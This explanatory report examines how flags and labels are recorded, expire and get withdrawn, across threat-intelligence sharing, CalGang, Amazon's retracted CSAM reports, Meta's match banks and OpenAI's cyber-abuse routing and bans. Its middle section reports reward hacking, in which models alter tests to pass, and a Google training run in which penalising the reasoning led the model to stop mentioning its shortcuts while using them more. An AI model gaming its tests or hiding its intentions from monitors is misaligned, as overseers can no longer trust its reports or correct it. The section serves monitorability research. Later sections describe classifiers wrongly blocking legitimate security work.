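A company that blocks addresses with scores of 50 or more would block this server for about four days with the printed value and just over one day with the intended value. The error is easy to miss because both curves start and end at the same points. An AI developer that adopts a decay formula should test it against a few values calculated by hand.

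Their other example is the hash of a malicious file, which they let expire after 60 days with δ = 0.3, so its score halves after about 49 days. The file is just as malicious on day 61, but they drop the hash because some security software can't handle millions of them. A low score can therefore mean that the evidence is old or only that the list is full, and someone contesting a flag would need to know which.

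Sightings keep scores up to date only if users report them. In January 2018, the MISP community that Iklody and colleagues describe held 1,048,405 items but had recorded only 10,219 sightings, so at most 1% of the items had one. The sightings included 30 confirmed false positives. It seems more likely that few users bothered to report mistakes than that the data was extremely accurate.

That community had 1,646 users from 845 organisations, with conflicting needs. Users who blocked traffic automatically wanted no false positives, while those who studied attackers wanted as many items as possible and found even false positives informative. A single store can serve both groups if it keeps old and mistaken items and lets each user decide which ones to use.

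### How good shared threat data is

The largest study of STIX data, *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people leave much of the format unused. It covers about 6 million STIX objects from ten public sources, dating from October 2014 to April 2023. More than 90% were malware signatures or web links. Only 0.09% of the indicators contained a rule that security software could apply directly, and over half gave their information in prose. Of the records describing attackers, 19% contained incorrect information. The headline findings don't give separate figures for confidence or expiry dates.

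How quickly items appeared in STIX depended on their type. About 72% of the links appeared there no later than on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many security tools. Malware signatures arrived much later. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025) reports that objects other than links took between 43 and 109 days to appear after an incident. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, so many signatures probably described attacks that were already over. A company should therefore count a flag's age from the event it describes, because a flag that arrives three months late looks new if the count starts when it enters the database.

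Duplicates were also common. Nearly 38% of the objects from individual providers were repeats, and the worst provider's rate was 69%. Across different providers, the rate was only 4%. One provider could therefore trigger a rule such as "block after three warnings" by sending the same warning three times.

A creator's name doesn't show how they reached a conclusion. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, submitted files containing marked network addresses and tracked where the addresses turned up. Once shared, a threat was almost always disrupted, but many companies kept their findings to themselves. According to SC Media, 67% of the 30 companies ran the files in an isolated test environment, but only 17% shared what they learned. A few companies did most of the sharing, so several warnings about one file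 may come from a single analysis.

The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) proposes an auditable record of each warning's origin, including where and when the threat was first observed, how deeply it was analysed, and which independent parties confirmed it. A recipient could then tell whether several reports of a threat were independent confirmations or copies of the same report.

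However, requiring confirmation can exclude new information. In *Helping hands*, Gañán, Moura and colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The coalition used VirusTotal to check the web domains that members submitted, and many didn't pass. This kept false positives low, but the blocklist mostly repeated what industry sources already had. An AI developer that ignores every flag until a second detector agrees could likewise miss new kinds of misuse that only one detector recognizes.

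### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules for social networks. The protocol lets independent services label accounts and posts, and lets apps choose which services to trust. According to the AT Protocol's *Labels*, each label identifies the service that issued it, the account or content it applies to, and a short value such as "spam". It also has a creation date and may have an expiry date. The issuer can tie a label to an exact version of the content. Otherwise, the label still applies after the author edits the text.

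Labels have no field for confidence, and the documentation advises against putting scores in the value until developers agree on a format. Some values, such as "scam", describe a problem, while others are instructions to apps. The value "!warn" is an instruction to show a warning and gives no reason, so an issuer that publishes only "!warn" shares its decision without the flag that led to it.

A signature shows which service issued a label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the label is correct. Services check signatures when they receive labels and often remove the signatures before passing the labels to users' apps.

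The issuer withdraws a label by publishing another with the same source, subject and value, a later date, and a marker that it negates the earlier one. Negating "spam" means only that others should disregard the earlier label. It doesn't establish that the subject isn't spam, just as de Kleer's "out" doesn't establish that a statement is false.

Only the most recent label for a given source, subject and value is current. Suppose a service labels an account "spam" because of one message, then does so again because of another. If it later finds that it misjudged the first message and negates the label, the account loses the label even though the second message was spam. The service needs its own record of both reasons to know that it should reissue the label.

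Software that misses a withdrawal will keep applying the label. Suppose the issuer creates a label on 1 June that expires on 1 July, then withdraws it on 5 June. An app that was offline on 5 June could wrongly apply the label for another 26 days. Without an expiry date, the error could last indefinitely.

The protocol lets issuers broadcast labels as a numbered stream, so a service that reconnects can request everything after the last number it processed. Issuers may keep the whole history available but don't have to. The reference page *com.atproto.label.subscribe_labels* lists an "OutdatedCursor" notice, which tells a service that its requested starting point is older than the available history. The service may then have missed withdrawals, and should fetch the issuer's current labels again if the issuer allows such queries.

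When an issuer withdraws a label, the stream keeps the negation but drops the original label. A new service can therefore follow the stream without applying the withdrawn label. But an auditor can't tell from the stream how long the label was in force, and would need a copy saved at the time.

### An expiry rule in a police database

CalGang is a database that California police agencies use to share information about suspected gang members. In 2016 it held more than 150,000 records on individuals. An agency normally had to document two criteria, such as a gang tattoo or being seen with known members, before entering someone. The software was supposed to delete a record after five years unless an agency added a new criterion, which restarted the five years.

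The California State Auditor (2016), in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System*, compared the entries for 100 people with the files of the agencies responsible. Of the 563 criteria in those entries, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. Many people still had enough valid criteria to stay in the database, but 13 did not. One man's record stated that he had admitted gang membership in a jail interview, but the interview notes showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with that gang.

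The auditor also found 628 people whose deletion dates were more than five years away, including 257 more than a century away. The software calculated each deletion date from the date of the latest criterion, and for several years it accepted criteria dated in the future. One criterion was dated 9992, so the software scheduled the record for deletion in 9997.

Other records had correct dates but stayed in the database past them. Of 104 records the auditor checked, 12 were overdue for deletion, all from one region where a server fault had disrupted automatic deletion for about two months. A programming error had kept three other people's records in the database for 7 to 13 years too long. Nobody had noticed, partly because the agencies reviewed only about 330 records a year.

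The 628 wrong dates affected about 0.4% of all records, so software applied the expiry rule far more reliably than people followed the rule about evidence. But a bad entry could also delay expiry, because one unsupported criterion was enough to keep a person's older entries on file for another five years.

A state law that took effect in January 2018 put the California Department of Justice in charge of the database and suspended its use until agencies had reviewed their records. The department lifted the suspension in March after checking a sample and certain criteria. The California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses* describes what followed. The auditor noted that 17 of 30 records from a May 2018 check lacked support, but the department replied that it had picked those 30 as illustrations. The full check removed 55 of 460 records, or 12%. Agencies deleted about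 15% of the more than 6,000 records checked over five rounds, some because an agency would not supply its files.

The California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations* lists the repair of automatic deletion as fully implemented. But a full review, which required agencies to recheck their evidence, was due by September 2019 and was still incomplete in August 2022. Sonoma County's sheriff, whose region had the worst results in the audit, declined to review the office's entries.

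Checking entries against files does not establish whether the files are true, a weakness that became obvious in Los Angeles. In 2016 the auditor found adequate support for 23 of the 25 people reviewed there, but had generally accepted what officers wrote in their notes. LAist (2020) reported that by July 2020 three Los Angeles officers faced charges of falsifying records and more than 20 were under investigation. The state blocked every agency's access to the city's entries, which made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names then in the database. Because the state knew which agency had made each entry, it could suspend all of the city's entries without first working out which were false.

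The database has kept shrinking. The figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2023* and the two reports that followed it.

| Year to 30 September | Records at the end | Records added | Records deleted on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19,146 | 1,956 | 6,743 |
| 2024 | 13,691 | 1,600 | 7,137 |
| 2025 | 9,948 | 1,982 | 5,650 |

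Expiry now removes far more records than challenges do. In the 2024 period, the California Department of Justice counted 25 requests for removal, of which agencies granted four. But expiry can't replace challenges, because someone an agency entered by mistake may have to wait years for their record to expire. According to the department, the current limit is five years for adults and three for minors, and new evidence can extend it.

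The 2024 checks also show the value of reviewing what a record depends on. Only 15 of 750 individual records failed (2%), compared with 154 of the 615 completed checks on whether a listed gang still qualified as one (25%). When a gang no longer qualifies, the rules require agencies to delete its members' records too, which is an example of deletion propagation. In 2016 the database had no retention period for gangs, so a gang's entry could outlast the evidence for it and still be used to justify adding new members.

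### What AI developers could borrow

Decay rates for server addresses don't apply to people. An internet provider can cut off a malicious server or give its address to a new customer, whom continued blocking would harm. Researchers can observe how long addresses stay malicious and set τ accordingly. Nobody can observe a user's intent that way, and it has no known half-life. CalGang's five-year and three-year periods are legal limits, not measurements of how long people stay in gangs. An AI developer that chooses 90 days for a flag on a user is also making a policy choice, and should explain that choice rather than present it as a measurement.

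Some flags at AI companies resemble flags on server addresses because they are attached to something that can change hands, such as a network address, a payment card or a stolen access key. A company could use its own records to estimate how quickly that happens. A hash match is different because the matched file never changes. The company needs a way to withdraw the flag if the hash list was wrong, but the flag's age alone is no reason to drop it.

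Unlike the people who share threat data, an AI developer also controls the software that creates its flags. It can refuse to store a flag that lacks a source, a confidence or an expiry date, though it should accept "unknown" as a confidence. It can reject future dates, except for expiry, and limit how far ahead an expiry date may be. A daily search for flags still in effect after their expiry date would have caught CalGang's overdue records within a day, if it had run separately from the deletion software.

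Short expiry dates with automatic renewal would limit the damage from missed withdrawals of flags shared outside the company. If each shared flag lasts 30 days and the company renews it only while the flag is still valid, a recipient who misses the withdrawal will stop using the flag within 30 days. A fault in the renewal system could make valid flags lapse everywhere at once, so the company might want longer periods for the most serious violations.

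## Cases of flags on training data and in training

By April 2026 Amazon had withdrawn more than a million flags it had sent to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The flags concerned images and videos that Amazon had collected from the public web to train AI models. For months, journalists and politicians had cited the flags as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

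### Amazon's reports

Before Amazon trains a model on web data, it compares hashes of the files with a database of known abuse material. Amazon's spokesperson said the company chose an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything. It removed all 1,098,047 matches before training and reported them to NCMEC.

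The reports came from a separate account, Amazon AI Services, which Amazon had created to report what its automated scans found in data for AI projects. The account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, or 84 a day. By Pfefferkorn's count, it filed about 380,000 in the first half of 2025, more than 2,000 a day.

Human reviewers verify hash matches in Amazon Photos, Amazon's photo-storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. But people reviewed the matches from training data only after Amazon had reported them. They confirmed 4,376 and rejected the other 1,093,671, which Amazon retracted.

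The scanner's error rate may not have looked alarming. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. But only about one item in 457,000 was a confirmed match, so false matches outnumbered real ones by about 250 to 1. Amazon could have discovered this by reviewing a single day's reports from early 2025. If precision was the same all year, about eight of that day's 2,000 reports would have been genuine.

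### How others read the reports

Amazon filed 78% of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in six months, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported the total, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline that described AI-generated images of abuse "flooding the internet".

The newspaper ran a correction a day later, explaining that the total also included attempts to generate such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed the main cause, which was the scanning of training data. A press release for a US Senate bill later cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The bill was meant to keep CSAM out of AI models, as were Amazon's scans.

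Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation on 29 January 2026. The same day, Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC that all 380,000 reports were matches to known CSAM of real victims. That was also wrong, though it was a natural reading of "hash match". The listed file is known material, but a match under a loose threshold shows only that another file resembles it. In an update the next day, Pfefferkorn wrote that many of the reports seemed not to involve CSAM at all. NCMEC had told her that it learned of the false positives only the week before. The public got the actual figures in April, when Amazon answered a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley.

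Pfefferkorn blames much of the confusion on the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox, but it isn't entirely clear how Amazon's reports got that label. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025. Those can't have come from Amazon's million reports, which NCMEC says didn't include the files. Amazon may have ticked a box for the whole report, or NCMEC may have classed the reports by the name of the account. Labels need provenance as much as flags do, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell who applied this one or on what basis.

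### Which information was missing, and why

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the file, its hash, or any information about where or how Amazon had found the match. The table lists what would have helped most.

| Missing information | What NCMEC could have done with it | Why NCMEC didn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the scan took place | Counted the reports separately from AI-generated images | The form had one box for every kind of AI involvement, and Amazon added no explanation |
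| The list entry that matched | Compared the file with the known image | The form had no specific field for it, and Amazon sent no hash |
| Threshold and match distance | Examined the closest matches first | Amazon didn't tell NCMEC about the loose threshold until January 2026 |
| Source address | Asked the website's host to remove the file | Amazon left it out |
| Review status | Set aside matches that nobody had checked | Amazon reported the matches before reviewing them |

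Amazon stored only "match" with each flag, so a flag for a near-identical copy looked the same as one for a vague resemblance. If it had also stored the match distance, which measures how much two hashes differ, reviewers could have checked a few hundred matches at each distance and worked out how precision fell as the distance grew. The company could then have reported the close matches at once and held the loose ones for review.

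NCMEC and Pfefferkorn disagree about how much the form was to blame. NCMEC says that it is modernizing its reporting system to allow more detail, but that companies decide what to include. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had chosen not to give detail. Pfefferkorn replies that NCMEC designs the form. She says it had known that companies ticked the box for different reasons since at least February 2025, when she and her colleagues interviewed its staff.

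A separate option for training data on the reporting form would probably have prevented the confusion with AI-generated images, whatever Amazon's attitude. But the form doesn't explain why Amazon's reports lacked source addresses. According to MediaPost, other companies used the same form to report material in training data and gave more detail about its origin.

Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that its scans "cannot provide the same detail" as tools for consumer services. This is true of user details, because a file copied from the web has no account holder for Amazon to name. But the file does have a web address, and Amazon later supplied addresses for the confirmed items where it could. Amazon could also have disclosed the loose threshold in one sentence in the form's free-text box.

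The missing addresses did the most harm in the 4,376 cases where the flag was right. When NCMEC knows where an image is, it can ask the host to take it down, and in 2025 removal took 2.6 days on average. It couldn't do this for Amazon's matches, so real abuse images may have stayed online for months after the scanner found them. NCMEC noted significant improvements in the account's reports in early 2026.

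Better categories alone may not prevent a repeat. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, recommends separating fully synthetic images, altered images of real children, and mixtures of the two. A real photograph found in training data fits none of these. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes standards to make companies' reports more useful to investigators. A standard could require companies to state whether a person had reviewed the file. Coop, a moderation tool from ROOST, supports human review by sending automatic matches to a review queue and guiding reviewers through the report.

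### What the retraction did not reach

Amazon's retraction was the first step of deletion propagation. The later steps depended on other organisations, and it is unclear how far those organisations got.

Sample code for a program that files CyberTipline reports, hosted on the software documentation site pkg.go.dev, offers retraction as an alternative to finishing a report. That would suit a company that notices a mistake while filing, but Amazon retracted reports months after sending them and hasn't explained publicly how. It also hasn't said whether it put the harmless files back into its training data. They were a tiny share of the billions of files it scanned, so any loss was probably small unless the false matches were concentrated in one kind of picture.

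In June 2026, NCMEC's page of 2025 data still included the Amazon reports in its totals. NCMEC explained there that the reports contained no actionable information about offenders or victims, but did not say that Amazon had retracted nearly all of them. The retracted reports made up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year and almost three-quarters of the 1.5 million it linked to generative AI. It was accurate to count them as received, but readers would also need to know how many reports had not been retracted.

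NCMEC has since revised its page on generative AI, raising the number of reports in which the role of AI was unclear from more than 133,000 in April to more than 200,000 by August. If the other categories stayed the same, all the categories together now total about 400,000, roughly what remains of the 1.5 million without Amazon's reports. In November Childlight cited NCMEC data for a total of more than 400,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). NCMEC may therefore have stopped including Amazon's reports in its AI total. The new figures don't show whether the retraction was the reason, since NCMEC had already been reporting Amazon's share separately.

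The error also remains in Childlight's index, as EconoTimes summarizes it. The index still lists 1.1 million reports from Amazon among the year's CSAM reports and attributes them to content that Amazon's model found, although a hash scanner found the files before Amazon used any of them to train a model. A database could have updated NCMEC's totals automatically when Amazon withdrew the reports, but it could not have updated a newspaper article, a press release or another institute's index.

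### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A mistaken flag on training data removes something a model might have learned from. A flag used as a penalty during training changes the model's behaviour directly and can also change what later flags mean.

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the work properly, such as altering the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2025 OpenAI gave a monitor access to a model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to get round the tests. During training, the model discovered two such hacks that affected nearly all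 of its tasks.

This kind of monitoring works best if the grader never scores the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training then shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to a good final answer. The reasoning can therefore reveal things that training discourages in the answer itself, including an intention to misbehave.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally broke this separation in one training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while solution features that Google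 associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how these figures fit together, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in 10,000 tasks at the start, and that number rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts the model didn't mention | 112 | 459 |

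A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working well. Even someone who read the reasoning without error would have counted about 10% fewer shortcuts, when there were actually 26% more.

The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. It probably stopped writing about it because the shortcut still helped it score well on the task. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

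### What later flags mean

After such a penalty, the monitor's flags may be as accurate as before, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a task contains no shortcut. In the example, suppose that the monitor stays the same throughout, catches every shortcut the model mentions and never raises a false alarm. At the start, it leaves 9,112 tasks unflagged, of which 112 (1.2%) contain a shortcut. At the end, it leaves 9,199 unflagged, of which 459 (5.0%) contain one. An unflagged task is then about four times as likely to contain a shortcut as it was at the start.

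Any estimate of how much the monitor misses should expire when developers start training against its flags, because a lower flag rate after that could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only for measurement. They can also use a flag to find and repair a faulty test, which removes the shortcut the test allowed without teaching the model to hide its reasoning.

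Similar accidents have affected models Anthropic released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

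### What a record would and would not have prevented

Besides the usual fields, a record of a training penalty needs the training run and the exact text that the detector scored. The Google penalty was an accident, so a record of what the engineers intended would have described a penalty on shortcuts and looked normal. A record of the actual input would have contained the model's reasoning, and a simple search could have found it.

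Someone has to search for faulty episodes, preferably before the main training begins. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 4,200 (0.92¹⁰⁰). If an error affects one episode in 10,000, the same check would miss it 99% of the time.

Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that can cover far more episodes. The developer changes only the reasoning in an episode and reruns the reward function. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Software could use this test to stop a training run, whereas a log would only record the fault for someone to find later.

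If the fault gets through, a record can still show which training runs the penalty affected and from what date a monitor's results are no longer comparable. It can also identify later models at risk, provided it covers more than one model's training. Redwood Research warns that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a new one, the new model could partly inherit the habit of concealment.

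To undo the training itself, the developer would have to return to a version of the model saved before the fault, if one exists. The record would show how far back to go.

A record would also miss some causes of misleading reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models trained with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty doesn't target talk of shortcuts, but the models still learned to hack the tasks while claiming in their reasoning to solve them properly. Redwood Research likewise suspects that the accidents at Anthropic are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's. It suggests that a model may not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, so penalties on the answer also affect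 the reasoning.

A model's reasoning could therefore be misleading even if an accurate record showed that no grader had ever scored it. To check for this, a developer has to compare the reasoning with the model's actions, as Google did when it looked for signs of hacking in the solutions.

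## Cases of flags on accounts and shared match lists

Nobody complained about Amazon's wrong matches because most of the files had no owner. People do complain when a company removes their posts or closes their accounts, and enough complaints about the same source can reveal that it is faulty. Complaints didn't reveal the problem soon enough when a cartoon was on one of Meta's match lists, and a fault at OpenAI affected programmers who got no notice that the company had flagged them. In a third case, the flag was correct, and the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done with it.

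Cases like these can show how a failure happens but not how often. One became public because an oversight body picked a user's appeal, another because a programmer read some logs, and a third because a flagged user killed eight people. Similar failures would be missing from the public record if nobody appealed, noticed or sued.

### A cartoon on Meta's match list

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with batons kicking and beating someone on the ground, above the words "Baton and Kick" in Spanish. Meta removed the post in January 2022 because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks hold hashes of images and videos, mostly ones that human reviewers have judged to break Meta's rules. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon, and Meta's software then removed copies of it across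 the platform.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in 2022. It found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of them had won. Yet the image stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta then decided that the cartoon had never broken its rules, and restored the post and other copies.

In the notation of provenance polynomials, each removal is labelled b·m, where b is the bank entry and m is the match between that entry and one post. A successful appeal cancelled one removal but left b in force, so the software could go on removing other copies. Setting b to 0 would have restored every copy at once, including those of people who never appealed. Meta probably had the field needed to do this, because it could find and restore other copies once the Board took the case. It lacked a step that counted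 successful appeals for each bank entry. Deletion propagation finds the decisions that relied on a known bad source, but Meta first needed to identify that source from the bad decisions that shared it.

The appeal that reached the Board was apparently one of the few that had failed. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company first removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, then upheld the removal on appeal under its policy on violence and incitement. If the bank entry rested on the first policy, the second reviewer had in effect rejected the reason for the entry even though the user lost. A count of successful appeals would leave out such a case, so the record has to include the policy each reviewer applied as well as the outcome.

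### How Meta changed its lists

The Board made three recommendations. The table gives Meta's responses as of June 2023.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Reassess entries that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Accepted in part, with gradual adoption by the teams that run the banks |
| Limit the time between identifying an entry for re-review and removing it | Accepted in principle, with a separate standard for each bank; in some banks, staff pull entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review |
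| Publish error rates for the banks, broken down by policy | Declined |

Most banks already had alerts for sudden rises in appeals. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry so that reviewers can look at it again. The pause happens after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough.

Meta doesn't give the numbers that trigger the pause, but even a cautious setting would have caught the cartoon early. Suppose the breaker pauses an entry when at least four of its first five appeals succeed. With a success rate of 98%, the chance of that is

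0.98⁵ + 5 × 0.98⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 99.6%.

The breaker would almost certainly have paused the entry after the first five of the 215 appeals Meta received. It would also rarely pause a good entry. If 5% of appeals against correct removals succeed, the chance that at least four of the first five succeed is about one in 33,000. The real chance is probably higher because several reviewers may misjudge the same image in the same way, but a mistaken pause only leads to another review.

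When reviewers decide that an image is harmless, they can also move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents later false positives. Withdrawal alone would not stop another reviewer from adding the same image again. An ignore entry needs a policy version too, because if Meta changed its rule on such images, an old entry could protect something the company now wants to remove.

Meta gave two reasons for declining to publish error rates. It thought figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context, and it pointed out that a later step may correct an error made in an earlier one. The cartoon case weakens the second argument, because the later step corrected about 211 removals but left their cause in place. The Board was also worried that Meta didn't measure the banks' accuracy for specific policies. Meta says it regularly evaluates individual banks, often using feedback from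 users. It could do this without measuring accuracy for each policy, since one policy may have several banks. Without published figures, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the cartoon was a rare mistake or a typical one.

An AI developer could use the same kind of circuit breaker for a hash-list entry, a classifier release or a rule, but it would work more slowly. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a faulty source would cause about 143 bans before the fifth appeal arrived. There are usually no appeals for training data, so a developer would have to review random samples instead.

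### Programmers moved to a weaker model

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that its automated cybersecurity classifiers might also affect legitimate security work. If a classifier flagged a request, OpenAI could send the request to GPT-5.2, an older model less capable at cybersecurity.

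Some of the people affected did not know this had happened. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer reports that Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response.

Users' posts from that week attribute some of the flags to a bug and suggest that OpenAI soon fixed it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an account of the fault, the number of people affected, or what it did with the mistaken flags. The evidence is enough to show that silent switching took place, but not how much of it the bug caused.

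These users were not told about the switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user pasted text that seems to come from the company and describes a plan to add notices of the switch to every version of Codex. With notices, users could have reported the problem sooner, although the false flags would still have occurred. A circuit breaker like Meta's depends on such reports. Users also need to know about a decision before they can appeal it.

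The risk that a notice would prompt an attacker to rephrase the request is not a very strong argument for switching silently in this case, because a determined attacker could have found the model's name in the logs. Someone doing ordinary work would have had little reason to look there.

Silent switching also makes the provenance of the model's output unreliable. A developer who compared the two models on 12 February might have credited GPT-5.3-Codex with answers from GPT-5.2. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises companies with compliance duties to account in their audit trails for the possibility that a session may run on a different model from the one they chose.

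### An exemption in place of a withdrawal

People who lost access to the stronger model could regain it by verifying their identity. If c is the flag and v is the verification record, a rule that switches flagged users unless they are verified has the label

c·[v = 0].

The label becomes 0 if the user verifies or if OpenAI withdraws the flag by setting c to 0, so the immediate result for the user is the same. But verification leaves the mistaken flag in the record, where it might still count towards a later decision, and doesn't help other people affected by the same fault. It also makes innocent users hand over identity documents to correct the company's mistake.

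That distinction could matter because flags on requests can accumulate. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, as of April 2026, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user joined the verification programme or the restriction ended. If OpenAI fixed the bug in February without withdrawing the flags it had caused, those flags could still have counted towards a restriction in March. OpenAI can find and withdraw such flags if each one is labelled with the classifier release or software version that produced it.

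*Ask HN* later reported that the switch to GPT-5.2 had come back despite verification. A new flag, a fault in the exemption or an unrelated routing problem could each explain this, but the customer could see only the model's name and so couldn't tell which it was.

OpenAI's later design is more open. By June 2026, users who met an extra safety check could choose to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI stated that the check would not silently switch models in Codex. It asked users who thought a block was mistaken to send support the exact message, the model, the time and, if they had one, the request ID. With a request ID, staff can look up the flag instead of guessing which of the day's requests caused it.

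### Bans for cyber abuse in autumn 2026

False flags led to harsher decisions that autumn. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* relays reporting by the technology site 404 Media that Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". Reverse engineering means taking a device or program apart to learn how it works, which both attackers and people checking their own gadgets may need to do. Users began reporting bans on 12 October. On 26 October, an engineer at the company described the blocks as "mostly accidental" and promised a fix.

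One of those banned was a security researcher known online as log4j, who had used OpenAI's tools to examine a Samsung television at home. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese-language report, the researcher announced the ban on 23 October and lost about $500 in credit with the account. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. OpenAI didn't mention reverse engineering in the email or explain whether any policy had changed.

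The account was still closed eight days after the engineer had publicly acknowledged the problem. If each ban had listed the flags and classifier release behind it, OpenAI could have found every ban that depended on the faulty judgement on 26 October and put those users first in the queue for review. Lifting all the bans automatically would have been risky, since some of the users might have been attacking other people's systems. The researcher was well known and had complained in public, so 11 days may not be typical.

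In some appeals, the reviewer may have evidence that the user doesn't. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user named sergeykomlev describes building a tool that let a company's own customers and administrators export account records. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for cyber abuse. The user appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal without identifying the request that had triggered the warning or the part of the policy it broke. The story is unverified, but code that exports account records could plausibly look like code for stealing them. Even if the warning was correct, the user had no way to learn what to avoid. OpenAI could have identified the request and the policy without revealing how its classifier works.

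### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 during scans for misuse, including activity that might further violence. The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but didn't refer her to the police.

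OpenAI confirmed a violation, so the flag was correct and better provenance would not have made it more accurate. The record also lasted, since OpenAI identified the account within 11 days of the attack. It is unclear why OpenAI banned the account without a referral, and whether anything from June could have led it to look again.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit attributes this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

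### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's published test for telling the police requires an imminent and credible risk to other people. If it applied a similar test in June 2025, the word "imminent" may have mattered a great deal. An attack that is eight months away isn't imminent, even if the person is already thinking about it. A company that applies the test only on the day of the flag will therefore tend to miss plans that develop slowly.

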